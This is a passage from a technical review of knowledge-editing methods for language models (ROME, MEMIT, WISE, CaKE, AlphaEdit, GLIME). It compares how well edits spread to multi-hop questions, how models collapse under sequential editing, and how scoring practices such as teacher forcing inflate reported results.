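where *δ*(*x*) is the change made by the edit, and *G*(*x*) is 1 if the incoming state represents the edited subject and 0 if it does not. ROME edits an early layer, here the fifth. Suppose the edit gives the United States a new capital and the question is again about Mathews. The prompt never names the United States, and the model works it out only after the fifth layer. *G*(*x*) therefore stays at 0, and the model gives the old capital. WISE, a method that edits a late layer, has the opposite weakness. If the edited fact comes first in the chain, the model may already have retrieved the old version before it reaches the edited layer.

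The accuracies on two-hop questions, in per cent, match this prediction:

| Method and model | Edited fact comes first | Edited fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, LLaMA-3 8B | 16.66 | 7.81 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.57 | 8.33 |
| WISE, LLaMA-3 8B | 49.85 | 67.36 |
| WISE, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.33 | 33.59 |

But the table also shows that depth cannot be ROME's main problem. Even when the edited fact came first, where the edit should take effect, the model edited with ROME answered correctly less than 17 per cent of the time. The Mugler case suggests another cause. ROME chooses its new value to make the model output "China", and this value may then suppress the next step.

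### How CaKE teaches a model to use a fact

CaKE trains the model on exercises that require the new fact, instead of calculating a weight change for each fact. If an edit makes PersonX a citizen of Japan, the training data begins with statements of this in several wordings, then adds two kinds of puzzle.

In one puzzle, three people wear red, blue and green clothes, PersonX is the one in green, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green. It has to work out who that is before it can use the new fact, so the fact has to be available in later layers. In the other puzzle, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must say which page shows PersonX's country. It needs the new fact first and then has to pass "Japan" on to the step that finds the page.

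The clothes and page numbers are made up, so the exercises don't reveal the capitals and currencies that a benchmark might ask about later. Yao and colleagues wrote templates for each type of fact and had another language model, GLM-4-plus, turn them into questions. Generating all the data cost about 20 dollars.

For the training they used LoRA, a standard technique that freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small addition to it:

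$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*A* and *B* are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension *r* is 8 in CaKE, and α is a scaling factor. CaKE adds an update of this form to the MLPs in every layer. Yao and colleagues say they trained all the layers because finding the best one to edit remained difficult. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that locating a fact does not show where to edit it.

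### Results on chains of facts

The main test was MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023 whose questions chain two to four facts, at least one of them edited. It gives one score for answering each step as a separate question and another for answering the whole chain. These are the results for LLaMA-3 8B on MQuAKE-CF, the part with false edits, in per cent:

| Method | Separate steps | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
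| Unedited model | 79.0 | 27.0 |
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| IFMET | 81.9 | 23.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |

The first row presumably gives scores for the original answers, which show that a model of this size often fails at chains even without an edit. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit did worse. CaKE got about twice as many chains right as any other method Yao and colleagues tried. It also helped with three- and four-hop questions, although the exercises only covered two hops, and the edited model's scores on general benchmarks stayed close to those of the unedited model.

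The most informative comparison is with plain LoRA, which trains on the new facts without the puzzles. On the 8B model, CaKE led LoRA by 30 points on chains, probably partly because LoRA learned the separate facts less well (66.0 against 90.6). LLaMA-3 70B gives a fairer comparison because the two methods were almost level on separate facts, at 93.1 and 93.5. CaKE still led on chains there, by 65.4 to 53.2.

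The same pattern holds for the 8B model on MQuAKE-T, which uses real changes over time. Plain LoRA scored slightly higher than CaKE on separate steps (92.3 to 91.5), but CaKE scored higher on chains (81.4 to 66.0). This is good evidence that the puzzles help a model use a fact and not only remember it. On the 70B model, CaKE's lead on MQuAKE-T fell to four points, so larger models may need this kind of practice less.

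### Is it the circuits or the practice?

The results show that the puzzles work, but not that they work for the reason Yao and colleagues give. Someone who had never looked inside a transformer might also think of training a model on two-step questions about a new fact. To test whether the circuit analysis helped, they would have needed to train another model on an equal number of reasoning exercises designed without it, and they report no such ablation.

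A more precise test would be to train one model only on the clothes puzzles and another only on the book puzzles. If the diagnosis is right, the model trained on clothes puzzles should improve mostly on chains where the edited fact comes second, and the model trained on book puzzles mostly on chains where it comes first. If both models improved equally on both kinds of chain, the benefit would probably come from general reasoning practice.

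IFMET is a partial control because it edits both early and late MLP layers but has no comparable exercises. It scored 23.2 per cent on chains, which suggests that editing at both depths is not enough. However, Yao and colleagues wrote their own version of IFMET because its code was not public, so the original might do better.

They also looked inside the edited models as they answered a question about the capital of Eddie Mathews's country, after an edit made him a British citizen. CaKE's model answered "London", MEMIT's "Moscow" and AlphaEdit's "Birmingham". The signals for the bridge entity and the relation at the last token were stronger in CaKE's model than in the other two. The theory predicts this, but it is only one example.

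CaKE's results also cover only part of the problem that the 2023 tests exposed. MQuAKE's chains correspond to the two compositionality criteria of RippleEdits, but Yao and colleagues did not run CaKE on RippleEdits, so we do not know whether, for example, the edited model would still name Prince's other siblings. They also leave reversed questions to future work. CaKE's exercises ask for PersonX's country and never for a citizen of Japan, so there is little reason to expect it to solve reversed questions.

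The comparison with in-context editing is also incomplete. The only prompt-based method in the study, MeLLo, got 16.1 per cent of chains right on the 8B model, but Yao and colleagues note that the model had trouble following MeLLo's required format. They did not try stating the new fact before the question, which did best on RippleEdits. They also required an immediate answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can retrieve one fact at a time, and ROME scored 86.8 per cent on separate steps, which suggests that its edits might do much better if the model could reason this way.

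### Does the architecture limit how far an edit spreads?

The transformer itself may be part of the obstacle. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small models on an artificial set of facts and compared four designs. The first was an ordinary transformer, and the second passed its input through the same layers several times. The other two were these same designs with an added shared memory, which the model read from at several points in its computation.

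Niu edited the first fact in a two-hop chain and counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only chains that the model had answered correctly before. The table gives the range over five training runs of each design:

| Design | Share of chains that gave the new correct answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.00–0.03 |
| Repeated layers | 0.04–0.30 |
| Ordinary transformer with shared memory | 0.71–0.96 |
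| Repeated layers with shared memory | 0.78–0.92 |

Niu concludes that an edit spreads when a fact is stored in an identifiable place that an editor can change and that later steps read again. Repeating the layers helped much less. With shared memory, though, editing one fact could also change between 5 and 50 per cent of the other facts stored in the same part of the memory.

The ordinary transformer failed even though the edited fact came first in the chain, so early edits missing a later step cannot explain the failure. The transformer may have memorized the answers to whole chains during training, much as the Mugler model could answer without being told about a home country. Niu does not claim that the result extends to models trained on natural language. If it does, an editor would have to teach an ordinary transformer the new fact separately for each position in a chain, which is roughly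 what CaKE's two kinds of puzzle do.

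## What happens to a model after many edits? Collapse under sequential editing

In the 2023 comparison by Yao and colleagues, ROME, MEMIT and MEND all got worse as edits accumulated. ROME declined between 10 and 100 edits, MEMIT declined less steeply beyond 100, and MEND was already much worse at 10. SERAC and T-Patcher, which leave the original weights alone, generally stayed stable. Yao and colleagues attributed the declines to each edit moving the weights further from their original state.

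Results in the same paper hint that the damage does not depend only on the number of edits. In tests that mainly used single edits, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 52.12 per cent on commonsense reasoning, compared with about 75 per cent for MEMIT and the methods that preserve the weights.

### Slow decline, then sudden failure

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the decline by editing GPT-J and GPT-2 XL one fact at a time. They drew four random samples of 1,000 false facts from CounterFact, with no subject repeated within a sample, so the edits did not contradict each other. Along the way, they checked whether new edits worked, whether earlier ones still held, and how well the model did on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

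With ROME, the decline had two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the model gradually lost earlier edits, its answers about similar subjects changed, and its task scores drifted down. Then, after roughly 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit caused the model to lose almost all the earlier edits and the ability to do the tasks, and new edits began to fail. Testing only the latest edit would have missed the first phase.

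MEMIT lasted longer, collapsing on GPT-J after about 1,400 edits made one at a time. It lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME, and the model's task scores held up. On GPT-2 XL, however, the model stopped recognising paraphrases long before it collapsed. MEMIT also failed to insert some facts even at the start.

Gupta and colleagues think the edited layer gradually becomes incompatible with the unedited rest of the network. The distance between the layer's current and original weights grew slowly, then jumped at the point of collapse. But accumulation does not explain the jump in ROME, because the facts that triggered its collapses also made a fresh model collapse when each was the first edit. These "disabling edits" moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. The facts that triggered MEMIT's collapse did not make a model collapse on their own.

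### A fault in ROME's code

The cause of the disabling edits turned out to be a programming inconsistency, which Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found two months later. ROME's formula uses a key *k\** that averages over several random contexts. The released code used this average in some places and the key from the plain prompt, *k*ₚ, in others:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v_* - Wk_p)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_p}$$

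In the intended formula, the denominator pairs *k\** with itself, so it is always positive. With two different keys, it can be close to zero, and dividing by it produces a very large weight change.

Gupta and colleagues corrected the code and made 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first separately and then one after another. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than one alternative, so random choice would score about 50.

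| Version of ROME and type of test | Edited fact | Paraphrase | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 |
| Corrected code, separate edits | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 |
| Original code, edits in a row | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 |
| Corrected code, edits in a row | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 |

The correction stopped the sudden collapse in these runs, but not the gradual damage. After 5,000 sequential edits, the score for similar subjects fell from 80.62 to 59.52. The model's average margin in favour of the right answer on questions about those subjects fell from 26 percentage points to 0.16. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that task performance still declines at scale and call this an inherent limitation of ROME.

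Yao's 2023 test predates the correction, so the faulty code may have caused part of ROME's decline between 10 and 100 edits. It cannot have caused MEND's decline, because MEND does not use this formula.

### Teacher forcing and other generous scoring

Researchers may also have overestimated how well edits worked in the first place. Many tests use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer and checks only whether it predicts the next one. Suppose the question is whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. A model that would have begun with a different name is still given "Horacio" and gets credit if it then predicts "Coppola".

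In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write their own answers, which another language model judged. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously got wrong, six editing methods succeeded an average of 38.5 per cent of the time after a single edit, whereas earlier studies had reported about 96 per cent.

Teacher forcing was one of four causes of the drop, and for most methods it was not the largest. Testers also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, when the prompt included task instructions, teacher forcing raised the score from 85.1 to 93.0 per cent, while cutting off the answer raised it from 55.6 to 78.3. When allowed to continue, edited models often repeated themselves or added something false. One correctly gave 1 April as the date of April Fools' Day, then wrote that it "ends at noon on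 April 2nd". Part of the drop therefore comes from models that produced the new fact but could not stop there, rather than from a failure to learn it.

The results were much worse for sequential editing. After 1,000 edits, success averaged only about 10 per cent across all methods and three models. ROME scored 0.1 per cent on every model, MEMIT at most 0.2, and WISE between 6.0 and 19.5. Even with generous scoring, ROME reached no more than 11.4 per cent. A form of ordinary fine-tuning did best, averaging 40.5 per cent.

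Yang and colleagues used the corrected version of ROME, so the coding fault cannot explain its failure. That failure contrasts sharply with the corrected version's 5,000 edits on GPT-J, but the two studies used different models, facts and scores, and it is unclear which of these differences matters most.

Yang and colleagues cite Yao's 2023 comparison and the WISE paper as examples of the practices they criticise, including teacher forcing. The 2023 paper's formulas measure whether the model's most probable answer matches the target, but don't specify whether the model had to produce the whole answer unaided. If Yang and colleagues are right, ROME's 99.18 per cent reliability on ZsRE overstates how often an edited model would write the new answer. In their own tests on that dataset, ROME's single edits succeeded between 60.8 and 82.0 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The portability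 scores use the same kind of formula and may also be too high.

### Keeping new facts outside the weights

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, argue that researchers should stop editing weights to make small updates. They tested ten methods without teacher forcing, making 839 edits in a row on one dataset and 1,301 on another. On Llama-2, ROME's success rates were 0 and 2.28 per cent, and MEMIT's were both 0. GRACE, which stores edited hidden states outside the weights, recalled over 90 per cent of the facts but less than 3 per cent when the question was reworded.

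Their alternative, Selective Contextual Reasoning, keeps the new facts as text. For each question, a search tool finds the most similar facts, the model selects one if any is relevant, and that fact goes into the prompt. With Llama-3.1 on the first dataset, this method answered 92.37 per cent of questions correctly, and 83.55 per cent when they were reworded. AlphaEdit, the best weight-editing method on that model, scored 58.52 and 42.43 per cent.

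This approach avoids collapse because the weights never change, but it is less successful with ripple effects. Its portability score in the same test was 35.29 per cent, well above AlphaEdit's 13.84, but it still failed most questions about a fact's consequences.

### The best editing methods in 2026

Weight editing has improved since then. AlphaEdit tries to limit the damage by confining each change to directions that should barely affect other stored facts. Jung, Son and Lim (2026) introduce GLIME in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*. GLIME trains a few MLP layers on each new fact, along with some earlier edits and examples of good general answers. It also removes any part of each update that overlaps with the directions of earlier updates.

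These percentages are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after 1,000 successive edits, without teacher forcing on the edited facts. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | Edited facts | Multi-hop questions | ARC | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 80.2 | 53.2 |
| Corrected ROME | 7.4 | 0.8 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
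| MEMIT | 1.4 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 18.4 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 2.8 | 77.8 | 20.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 7.9 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 18.4 | 77.2 | 48.6 |

Collapse after 1,000 edits is no longer inevitable. ROME and MEMIT reduced the model's ARC score to roughly the level of guessing, but AlphaEdit and GLIME lowered it by only three points. In a longer test, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME remained much more stable up to 5,000. AlphaEdit's success also depended heavily on the scoring method. On Qwen2.5-7B, it got 98.6 per cent of the edited facts right with teacher forcing and 20.1 per cent without it.

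Standard locality tests may also miss damage less severe than collapse. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that these tests usually compare the edited model with a reference answer instead of with the unedited model. Before editing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge matched the reference answer for only about a third of the unrelated questions in ZsRE.

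Liu and colleagues instead measured how often editing left the model's most probable first token unchanged on unrelated questions. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, the token stayed the same 46.0 per cent of the time with MEMIT and 32.6 per cent with AlphaEdit, although a standard test had put AlphaEdit slightly ahead. A different first token does not always mean a different answer, so the measure may exaggerate the harm. They also made all the edits in one batch, so the results do not show how the shift in unrelated outputs grows over a sequence of edits.

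### What Yao's work does about collapse

Yao's most direct contribution is co-authoring WISE (2024), whose first author is Peng Wang. WISE stores edits in a separate side memory and uses a router to choose between it and the original weights. This protects some of the model's abilities, as its ARC score shows, but the router is unreliable. In a test on Llama-2, He and colleagues found that it sent only about 30 per cent of tokens to the correct memory. WISE's low score for edited facts after 1,000 edits suggests that a separate memory is not enough on its own.

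Yao also co-wrote *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), which studies conflicting edits, including edits that reverse earlier ones. Such conflicts make it harder to update a model over several years, but they do not explain the collapses Gupta and colleagues observed, because none of their samples contained two edits to the same subject.

The evidence for CaKE is a table of general benchmark scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.80 to 63.38, while CaKE left it at 71.76. ROME also lowered the score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, by about ten points, while CaKE raised it slightly. On LLaMA-3 8B, the two methods scored almost the same on MMLU, 62.98 for CaKE and 62.95 for ROME, down from 63.83 before editing.

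Yao and colleagues do not report how many edits they made before running these benchmarks, or whether they made them in sequence. MEMIT's results suggest that they did not make a long sequence of edits. MEMIT's four LLaMA scores in the table are all within 0.01 points of the unedited model's, whereas 1,000 successive MEMIT edits ruined similar models in the tests by Yang and by Jung. The table is good evidence that CaKE did little harm to the model's general abilities under the conditions tested, but it does not show that a model would keep those abilities after many sequential CaKE edits.

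CaKE's design also includes little to prevent collapse. It trains small LoRA additions to the MLPs, and in tests by He and colleagues, a related method called AdaLoRA retained almost none of its edits after a full sequence. CaKE's more varied exercises might make it more robust, but that would need to be tested separately.

The portability and circuits work does not address collapse. The portability test mainly measured the effects of single edits, and CaKE was designed to fix multi-hop reasoning. The CaKE paper mentions collapse after sequential editing and cites other researchers' work on stability, including AlphaEdit.

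Jia-Chen Gu, one of CaKE's co-authors, is also first author of *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which found that editing could seriously weaken reasoning and question answering. That paper's remedy, RECT, keeps only the largest weight changes from each edit. It did not solve sequential editing either. On Llama-3.1, He and colleagues found that RECT's average score across their four measures fell from 49.36 after 10 edits to 7.89 after 100.

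A model in long-term use would need both stability and multi-hop reasoning. With GLIME, the most stable weight-editing method in Jung and colleagues' comparison, the edited model answered only 18.4 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly after 1,000 edits. CaKE did much better on multi-hop questions in the tests reported in its own paper, but Jung and colleagues did not test it.
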